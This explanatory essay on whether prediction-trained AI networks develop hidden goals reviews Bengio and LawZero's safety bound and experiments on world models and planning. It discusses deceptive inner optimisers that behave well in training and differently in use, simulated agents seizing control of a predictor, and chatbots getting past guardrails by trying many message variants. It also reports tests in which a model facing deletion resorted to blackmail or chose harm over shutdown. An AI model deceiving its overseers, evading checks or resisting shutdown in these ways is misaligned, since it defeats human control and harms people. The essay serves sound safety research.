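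Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world model takes a million bits to describe and a search takes 10,000. The deceptive network needs another 300 bits for the goal and the other additions, while an honest predictor needs 50 for the instruction to output its best estimate. If prediction doesn't require search, the deceptive network is 10,250 bits longer than the honest one. If both need the search, it is only 250 bits longer, so simplicity would still favour the honest predictor, but much less strongly. The real numbers are unknown, and description length is only a rough guide to what gradient descent finds.

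### Would training remove a half-formed schemer?

A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that hidden goals are unlikely because gradient descent changes a network gradually. A network that hides its goal perfectly would probably develop from one that hides it imperfectly. The imperfect version would sometimes mistake training for real use and give a less accurate forecast in order to influence people. The gradient would then weaken whatever produced the error. With recorded data, trying to influence people has no benefit that could offset the lost accuracy.

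For example, suppose a hidden component shifts a forecast by 0.3w whenever the network judges that it is in real use, and that it makes this judgement wrongly in a fraction ε of training cases. If the forecasts are otherwise correct, the added squared error and its slope are

added loss = ε(0.3w)²

slope = 0.18εw

With ε = 1% and w = 1, the slope is 0.0018, so training reduces w. With ε = 0, the slope is zero, so training neither weakens nor strengthens the component.

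The post's author replied that the inner optimiser would behave like a harmless predictor throughout training, at first because it was too limited to do anything else and later because it was deceptive. The commenter answered that this assumes a fully formed schemer from the start. A network that could recognise when it was in real use might instead crash at that moment, or display a picture of a paperclip, and it would fit the training data just as well. A good fit is therefore no reason to expect a schemer in particular, without some reason why planning would develop and crashing wouldn't, such as Hubinger's suggestion that planning shares its machinery with prediction.

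An action-conditioned predictor may easily be able to distinguish training from use. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from movements that people had made, but in use its planner has the network predict the results of hundreds of random movements in each round. The network could treat these random movements differently without making any errors in training. But it has learned only from video and robot movements, so it has little basis for a plan to influence its operators. LawZero's predictor would learn from text about people, computers and AI training, which would give it a much stronger basis for one.

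### Agents inside a simulation

A predictor that models people in detail might contain an agent as part of a forecast. Byrnes imagines someone who suspects that they live in a simulation and would try to break into the computer running it if they found evidence. A predictor that simulated this person step by step might carry out the same operations the person would use to take control of the predictor, so the simulated person's goal could have real effects.

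Byrnes thinks the logic is sound but is mildly optimistic that the problem is manageable. When the predictor is part of a larger agent, it does limited computation for each query, and the agent could learn not to request detailed simulations of minds that might be hostile. Another commenter pointed out that a simulated agent might take over early in training, before the larger agent had learned to avoid such requests. Byrnes agreed that safe motivations would have to develop before dangerous abilities, and wished he had better ideas for avoiding a race between the two.

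The real person never finds evidence of being inside a predictor, so a simulation in which they do is already an inaccurate forecast. Training would correct this error if it affected the prediction of a recorded event. The simulated person would also need to discover how the predictor works and which of their thoughts could alter it. This seems far-fetched for a predictor that represents a pedestrian only as someone who wants to cross the road, but it becomes more plausible as simulations get longer and more detailed.

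A simulated agent can also influence people if a user asks what a skilled fraudster would say and then believes the answer. LawZero's separation of claims from facts is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues add that if a predictor attributed its data to a hidden malicious agent, it would also predict harm from that agent, which should make the guardrail stricter. That helps only if the predictor reports the harm it predicts. A malicious process in the weights might instead give reassuring answers, and their paper relies on its safety bound to show this is unlikely.

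### A bound on dangerous predictors

The bound limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors would lead to serious harm, whether or not an inner optimiser causes those errors. It compares each predictor with an ideal forecaster, Pₙ, which applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the n records in the training data.

The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then consider a predictor Q deployed behind the guardrail, which uses Q's own estimates to block harmful answers. The residual risk of Q is the amount by which its deployment raises the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers:

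a(Q) = max(0, logit Pₙ(H | deploy Q with the guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer))

Here logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe. For example, if deployment raised the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the residual risk would be about 1.65, so the predictor would be dangerous if A_safe were 1.

A predictor without any goal is still dangerous in this sense if its mistakes let enough harm through the guardrail. Having a goal doesn't make a predictor dangerous if the goal is harmless.

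Bengio and colleagues next sort predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. This is necessary because training strongly favours a low loss, so the share of dangerous predictors among all random networks says little about trained ones. Within a band, two quantities matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
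- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band, at any step.

The theorem then states that at every step t of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The following numbers are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Multiplied by | Dangerous after training, per million | Chance of ending in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
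| High | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 5 | 20 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 10 | 20 | 60% |

The probability of a dangerous predictor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 20, or 18.2 in a million. R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 10, so the bound is 40 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst factor, even though they come from different bands. If training multiplied the share in the low band by 100,000 instead of 10, the bound would rise to 40%, so it isn't enough for dangerous predictors to be rare at the start.

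### Why the two factors might be small

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. For this to happen, its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

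In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes the same argument using the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good, a player who moves at random has about a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row. Bengio concludes that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors, so training is very unlikely to find one by accident.

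C_bad may be small because consequence-invariant training does not depend on what a predictor's answers cause, so it has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if some feature that affects the optimiser, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss, were more common among them.

An appendix combines these considerations in a more detailed bound for a single loss band:

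share of dangerous predictors ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

K measures how much accidental biases in training can raise the share, and K₀ measures how much the initial random weights favour dangerous predictors. N is the number of different error patterns that could produce the harm. The last term represents rarity. In it, d is the number of ways predictors in the band can vary, roughly the number of possible questions, and Ψ measures how unusual a harmful pattern is in each of those ways. Bengio and colleagues expect d to be so large that the last term outweighs the others.

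In the simplest case, an error is equally likely to point in any direction of a d-dimensional space, and it causes harm only if a large part of it lies in m particular directions. With invented values of d = 10,000 and m = 100, those directions contain 1% of the squared error on average. The chance that they contain at least 5% is below about 2 × 10^−90.

But according to the paper, such predictors can stop being rare if the loss hardly changes along the harmful directions, because predictors in the same band can then differ greatly along them. Suppose that nearly all the variation within a band is confined to 200 directions, including the 100 harmful ones. The harmful directions would then contain about half of the squared error on average, and almost every predictor in the band would exceed the 5% mark.

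### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues conjecture that R_shell is small, but say they haven't formally established this for any specific scenario. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and they argue that it is small but don't prove it. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

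The ideal forecaster, Pₙ, must be safe too. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that Pₙ behind the guardrail keeps the total risk below A_safe. They also measure harm using Pₙ's own estimates, so the bound doesn't protect against hazards that the training data don't reveal.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. If the predictor gets ever closer to Pₙ, and Pₙ behind the guardrail is safe, then the system's risk approaches a safe level. This result applies only in the limit of unlimited training, while the main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that engineers can build.

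LawZero has described the result more strongly than the paper does, saying that its training "does not produce a schemer". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is closer to the paper. It presents the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### One cause for many errors

The figure of 10^−20,000 depends on the errors being independent, but a neural network computes all its answers with the same weights. Suppose a fraction q of the predictors in a band have a single flaw that causes all n errors at once, and the others make each error independently with probability p. The share that make all n errors is then

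q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If q is one in a billion, the result is one in a billion, even with p = 1% and n = 10,000. Adding more critical turns hardly changes the result. The flaw could be ordinary. For example, a guardrail that underestimated harm whenever a message was calm and polite might approve every turn of a gentle but manipulative conversation.

An inner goal could have the same effect. To lower its harm estimates whenever this helped some plan, a network would need only one goal and one search, rather than 10,000 separate mistakes. LawZero's predictor carries no memory from one question to the next, which Bengio and colleagues count as protection against strategies that need such a memory. However, copies of the same network can coordinate without one because they all apply the same rule.

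In the Go example, a network trained only to predict strong players' moves can make many good moves in a row, although its training never rewards winning. The same learned patterns produce all of these moves, so a long run of them is far more likely than 100 lucky guesses. The recorded players were trying to win, and LawZero wants to prevent its predictor from imitating people like this. Still, the example shows that an outcome can be extremely rare among random networks and common among trained ones, even if nothing in the loss refers to it.

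These points are consistent with the theorem, because R_shell and C_bad include correlated errors by definition, but they weaken the reasons for expecting the two factors to be extremely small.

The best reply is that a flaw affecting many questions is easier to detect in training than one affecting a single question. The paper requires a minimum share of the training questions to concern safety. If that share is 5%, and a flaw makes the predicted probability of harm 0.3 too low on all of them, the flaw adds 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045 to the average squared error, which gradient descent can reduce by correcting the flaw. This reply is convincing for the guardrail that underestimates the risk of polite messages, if such messages appear in training. It is less convincing for a network that answers honestly in training and differently in use, because its errors may occur only on questions that training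 never samples. Byrnes and Hubinger were arguing about whether gradient descent would produce such a network.

Errors can also become coordinated when another system searches for them. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a policy much smarter than its guardrail could find questions on which the guardrail is wrong. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful messages, independently of one another, and a hostile chatbot can try 2,000 versions of each message. The chance that at least one version gets through on every one of the 10,000 turns is about 99.998%, even though the goal is entirely the chatbot's.

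Bengio's remedy is to have the predictor estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject questions when the estimated reliability is low. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial questions.

### Knowledge that the predictor doesn't report

Bengio and colleagues also want the hidden facts proposed by the Explainer to show the reasoning behind a forecast. The predictor gives each of these facts a probability, so a false reassurance that was inconsistent with the steps that led to it would raise the training loss.

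Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to make a model's answers reflect what it internally represents. Some of the network's representations might not be expressible in words, and an inner optimiser could use them to steer safety-critical answers while giving generally coherent explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to make coordinated errors of the kind the bound covers. But the second part of this reply assumes that such errors are rare, so it can't be evidence that they are.

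In the talk, Bengio accepted that a predictor's answers might leave out some of what it had learned. He argued that its confident answers would still be trustworthy, given enough data and computing power, and that a guardrail could treat uncertainty as a reason to refuse. He also said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in the meaning of the hidden variables, and suggested testing for it. If "this is harmful" came to mean "people would call this harmful", for instance, the predictor might miss every harm that people hadn't noticed, so a single cause would again produce many errors.

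### How the claims could be tested

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, criticises Bengio's 2025 theorem, which bounds the probability of harm if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. The draft argues that a guarantee is only as good as the check on its conditions. For a system used across open-ended domains, it argues, checking this condition amounts to confirming that the system's world model is adequate, which is a large part of the original safety problem. The 2026 theorem raises a similar difficulty, because to know that C_bad is small, one must already know that training doesn't strongly favour dangerous predictors.

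The draft says its criticism isn't a refutation, and the 2026 paper proposes experiments. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and look for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. They could also choose a harmless stand-in for danger and check whether the loss's gradients or curvature predict which networks have it. If they do, training may be able to concentrate on such networks by accident. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because a few thousand networks are too few to confirm a probability of one in a billion.

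## What have experiments on trained models found?

Most experiments on trained predictors measure how often a system completes a task. This success rate depends on the system's skill as well as its goals, so a higher rate alone doesn't show that a predictor has acquired a goal. Some experiments change the predictor, the planner or the goal separately, which makes it easier to tell what each contributes.

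### Does learning to predict help a model act?

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the results of actions before training them to act. They began with recordings of experts doing tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. At each step, they had the model propose other actions, carried these out and recorded what followed. Entering an invalid date in a booking form, for example, might produce an error message. The model then learned to predict the next state s′ from the state s and the action a, by minimising

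L = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

After that, the same weights learned to imitate the experts' actions. Neither stage used a reward.

The team compared this method with imitation alone, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Learning to predict before imitating improved results in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 18.4 points. The largest gain was on the shopping site, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. The method also helped with unfamiliar tasks, such as new versions of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the largest model's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

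These gains are in skill. A model that has learned how a shopping site responds to clicks will be better at buying either a blue shirt or a red one. Which shirt it tries to buy still depends on its instructions and on what the experts did when given similar ones.

Some of the improvement could also come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the model learns about the world. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this possibility for a related method that uses reinforcement learning. The model never chooses an action during this training. It reads what has happened so far and which action somebody took, reasons in writing, and predicts the next observation. It receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough to a target text and 0 otherwise.

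The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first copy's targets were the true next observations. The second copy's targets were real observations from other moments, so they usually didn't match the action. The third copy received rewards by coin flip, whatever it predicted. Each copy then made 64 attempts at every ALFWorld task, with a list of the available actions at each step:

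| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting than before, yet it tripled the success rate. Training on true observations gave a success rate less than three points higher than that. When the researchers removed the list of actions, the copy trained on true observations did worst, succeeding in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the copy trained on mismatched observations and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips. The untrained model hardly ever succeeded without the list.

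Training changed the three copies' behaviour in similar ways. The untrained model spent about 25% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, while the trained copies spent 2% to 3%. The trained copies also compared possible actions more often before choosing one. In one attempt, the copy with mismatched training predicted that a microwave wouldn't heat an apple, tried it anyway and went on to complete the task. Che and colleagues don't explain why random rewards have this effect, but they found it again on a benchmark of visual websites, where coin-flip training raised the share of 201 tasks that a model solved at least once from 34.8% to 39.8%.

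A further experiment calculated the rewards as before but shuffled them among the model's predictions for the same situation. With mismatched targets, prediction accuracy rose from 27% to 50% while success per attempt fell from 34.6% to 31.7%, so a model can get better at predicting while getting worse at acting.

The results also give some evidence that training did not give the model a goal of its own. ALFWorld has six kinds of task, including heating an object, cooling one and cleaning one. With the list of actions, every trained copy improved on all six. A model that had gained a goal such as heating things would probably do worse when the task was to cool them. The model could still have a goal that is compatible with all six tasks, but the results can be explained without one.

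The audit doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Zhang and colleagues used a different training method and followed it with imitation training. They also tried a method that used the same alternative actions but not their results. On the shopping site, this method improved the largest model by 5.8 points, while learning to predict improved it by 11.3, which suggests that the results were useful. But the method also differed in other ways, and its training was unstable. Their main comparisons don't include mismatched results, so they can't show how much of the gain depended on accurate knowledge. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

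A model may use its predictions when it decides what to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a language model trained to predict its environment often used its written reasoning to predict the likely result of a command, then changed its plan before running anything. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions in this reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This resembles planning, but the user still supplied the task. Better forecasting also doesn't always lead to better advice. In the strategy game of *CivWorldBench* (2026), two advisers with lower scores on one forecasting test improved the player's decisions more than an adviser with a higher score.

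### How much of the behaviour comes from the planner?

Researchers can keep a predictor's weights fixed and replace the planner. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with several predictors of the type LeCun proposed, in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* The planner searched for actions whose predicted result was close to a goal image. The table compares DINO-WM, an earlier model, with the team's own predictor. In the Wall task, a dot must go through a door into another room. In Push-T, a pusher must move a T-shaped block into place, and in Reach, a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a target point.

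| Predictor | Search method | Wall | Push-T | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Cross-entropy method | 64.1% | 66.0% | 44.8% |
| DINO-WM | Nevergrad | 25.3% | 47.6% | 28.1% |
| DINO-WM | Gradient descent | 0.1% | 8.1% | 62.2% |
| Terver and colleagues' | Cross-entropy method | 78.8% | 70.2% | 58.2% |
| Terver and colleagues' | Nevergrad | 35.4% | 48.0% | 29.3% |
| Terver and colleagues' | Gradient descent | 1.1% | 9.1% | 55.3% |

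The cross-entropy method is the search method that V-JEPA 2-AC used, and Nevergrad is a library of optimisation methods. With the team's own predictor, success on Wall ranged from 1.1% to 78.8% depending on the search method. Changing the predictor while keeping the best search method made a difference of only about 15 points. Gradient descent improves a plan by small adjustments, so the dot often got stuck against the wall or at the edge of the picture. Gradient descent worked well on Reach, where the arm can usually make steady progress towards the goal.

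Terver and colleagues also trained two predictors that received the action in different ways. On Wall, the two had the same prediction errors, both in training and on held-out recordings. But the planner consistently chose moderate movements with one predictor and occasionally chose very large ones with the other. The team couldn't fully explain this. Predictors with the same errors on recorded data can therefore lead a planner to behave differently, though the difference may come from errors on unusual actions rather than from a predictor having a goal.

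One can test how well a predictor guides the choice of plan by carrying out the plans that the planner rejected as well as the one it chose. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* with the published versions of the same two predictors. On Push-T, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of trials when the search had five rounds of 64 candidates, and in 67.4% when it had 30 rounds of 300. In a maze, a single plan from the larger search succeeded in 77.1% of trials, and replanning after each action raised this to 91.0%.

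After the larger search in the maze, the final candidate with the best predicted result succeeded in 75.7% of trials, while a random final candidate succeeded in 76.9%. The predictions had helped the search find good plans, but they no longer helped it choose among the last few hundred candidates. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor's forecasts rank the available actions.

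Zhang and Li then scored the final candidates from a smaller search by the images they actually led to, so the predictor played no part in the scoring. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, the result improved from 0.61 to 0.06 in the maze but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. So the predictor caused most of the bad choices in the maze, while the distance used to compare images with the goal caused most of those on Push-T.

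Another test replaced each trial's goal with the goal of a different trial. On three of four tasks, the ranking of the planner's final candidates was then no better than chance, as expected if the preference came from the goal image. Among other candidates, such as recorded actions, the wrong goal still gave somewhat better choices than chance. This comparison did not use the predictor, so the result is not evidence that the predictor has a hidden goal. It could arise because some action sequences end fairly close to most goals, such as those that end in the middle of a maze.

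A planner's success also depends on which target it aims at. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner can get stuck even with perfect predictions if it scores plans by their distance from the final goal. Someone standing behind a wall may first have to move away from the goal to reach the door, and a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead will score staying put higher. The paper reports that planners using the same frozen predictors reached goals they had missed before when they aimed at nearby targets taken from recorded experience. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested four trained models in a simulation of two rooms and also attributes planning failures to this distance score.

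*Search or Scoring?* (2026) compares planners with a policy trained on the same demonstrations. On 96 Push-T problems, a search that started from demonstrated actions solved 80, and the policy solved 41. On 168 robot-arm problems, the policy solved 128 and an average of demonstrated actions solved 127, but letting the world model choose among the demonstrations solved only 80.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on goals. The researchers gave a planner a series of images to work towards in order to close a door, and compared a trained predictor with one that had random weights. When they added snow to the camera's view, the planner succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with the trained predictor and in none with the untrained one. In a clear view, with a slightly older image encoder, it succeeded in 28 trials with the trained predictor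 and 27 with the untrained one. The untrained predictor had learned nothing, so it can't have learned the goal of closing the door. The system still closed the door reliably in the clear view because the planner and the images supplied the goal.

### Finding a plan inside a network

A network without a separate planner may still plan internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network outputs moves directly and has no built-in predictor or search.

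Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from these numbers the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

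When the researchers plotted the readings for all squares on one board, they saw routes from the boxes to the targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grew at once. The network sometimes abandoned a short route that turned out to be blocked and found a longer one. The routes predicted the network's later actions more accurately when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before its first move.

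To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. If g stands for the 32 numbers at a square and w for the direction that a probe associates with a reading such as "never step here", the change is

g′ = g + w

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. When they added "never" to squares along the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long route, the player took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, the same method made the player push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of a similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

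Altering the network's plan altered its behaviour, which is strong evidence that the network plans. The boxes still ended up on the targets, so the researchers had changed the plan without changing the goal. But training had rewarded the network for solving puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained only to predict would develop plans of its own. Bush and colleagues also cite Brinkmann and colleagues, who reverse-engineered what a transformer had learned from a symbolic reasoning task, but Bush and colleagues consider that a much simpler form of reasoning than planning.

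If researchers probed a predictor and found a plan, that plan might only be a forecast of someone else's plan. To show that the predictor had its own goal, they would have to find a part of the network that compares possible forecasts by the effects each would have, and then show that altering that part changes the forecast.

### Measuring goal-directedness

None of these experiments measured whether an action-conditioned predictor is goal-directed without its planner. Simply removing the planner wouldn't be a useful test, because forecasts can't affect anything unless something acts on them.

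The nearest measurement on large trained models is in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). It asks whether a model makes full use of its abilities when it has a task, such as building a tower from blocks whose heights it must measure. The score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the best result that the model's abilities allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

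Suppose a model builds a tower 50 centimetres high, where random choices would give 20 and the best use of its measuring ability would give 60. Its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes the best use of the measurements it has. Unlike a success rate, the score therefore separates effort from skill. But it measures how fully a model pursues the task in its prompt, and a predictor that only outputs the next state receives no task. A high score also wouldn't show that a model had a goal nobody gave it.

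Hudson's simulated predictors and Krueger and colleagues' small learners come closer to being agents in another way, because some influenced outcomes to make those outcomes easier to predict. In both cases, the researchers had set up training or selection to reward this.

### Do a language model's outputs make it an agent?

The online post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that language models are entirely predictors and are becoming agents for that reason, whereas some researchers regard prediction and agency as separate. A model's words become part of its next input, as do the results of its commands if a program carries them out. The model's outputs and its surroundings then form a control loop, in which the model can make its own predictions come true.

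The post defines an action as, roughly, a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". It defines a goal as something that the predictor expects to happen and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" counts as a goal, but "The sun will rise" doesn't, because it will happen anyway.

The main evidence, which the post takes from a Google DeepMind report, comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, an AI about to be deleted had access to material it could use for blackmail. Gemini often recognised such tests as artificial but still behaved unethically in about a quarter of those cases. It was more likely to misbehave when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a trap. The post argues that a system with a stable preference would favour the same outcome in every setting, whereas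 a predictor continues whichever story seems most coherent.

The post also cites an experiment from the paper *The Artificial Self*, in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity had about as much effect on its choices as changing its goal.

Both findings show that context strongly influences what these models do. They don't show that prediction produced the behaviour, because Gemini had also been trained further to satisfy people. A system with a stable preference for giving its testers what they expected would also behave differently in a puzzle than in a trap.

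The definition of a goal is also too broad. Someone who drinks a glass of water expects the glass to be empty afterwards, and this depends on their action, so "the glass will be empty" would count as a goal too. The person's real goal determines how they would respond to a change. If the glass had a hole, it would empty by itself, but they would still drink from a bottle. The post's definition omits this response to change, which is the main feature of a goal-directed disposition. The post acknowledges that the definition doesn't yet cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

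A loop between outputs and inputs lets a predictor's forecasts influence events but doesn't give the predictor a goal, as with the model that learned from a stock ticker. To show that a language model is steering events towards an outcome, researchers would have to block the outcome it seems to favour and see whether the model finds another way to bring it about. The Gemini tests in the post didn't do this.

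The argument applies better to some networks than to others. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't predict which action the robot will take, so it can't make self-fulfilling predictions about its own actions. A network that predicts the next action and sends that prediction straight to the motors does fit the post's description, but it is already a policy.

The author also points out that some results of this kind disappear when researchers give the model more options, and that current models can behave in many inconsistent ways across contexts. One would expect this of a system that takes its aims from the situation, and it is evidence against the model having a fixed goal that it pursues everywhere.
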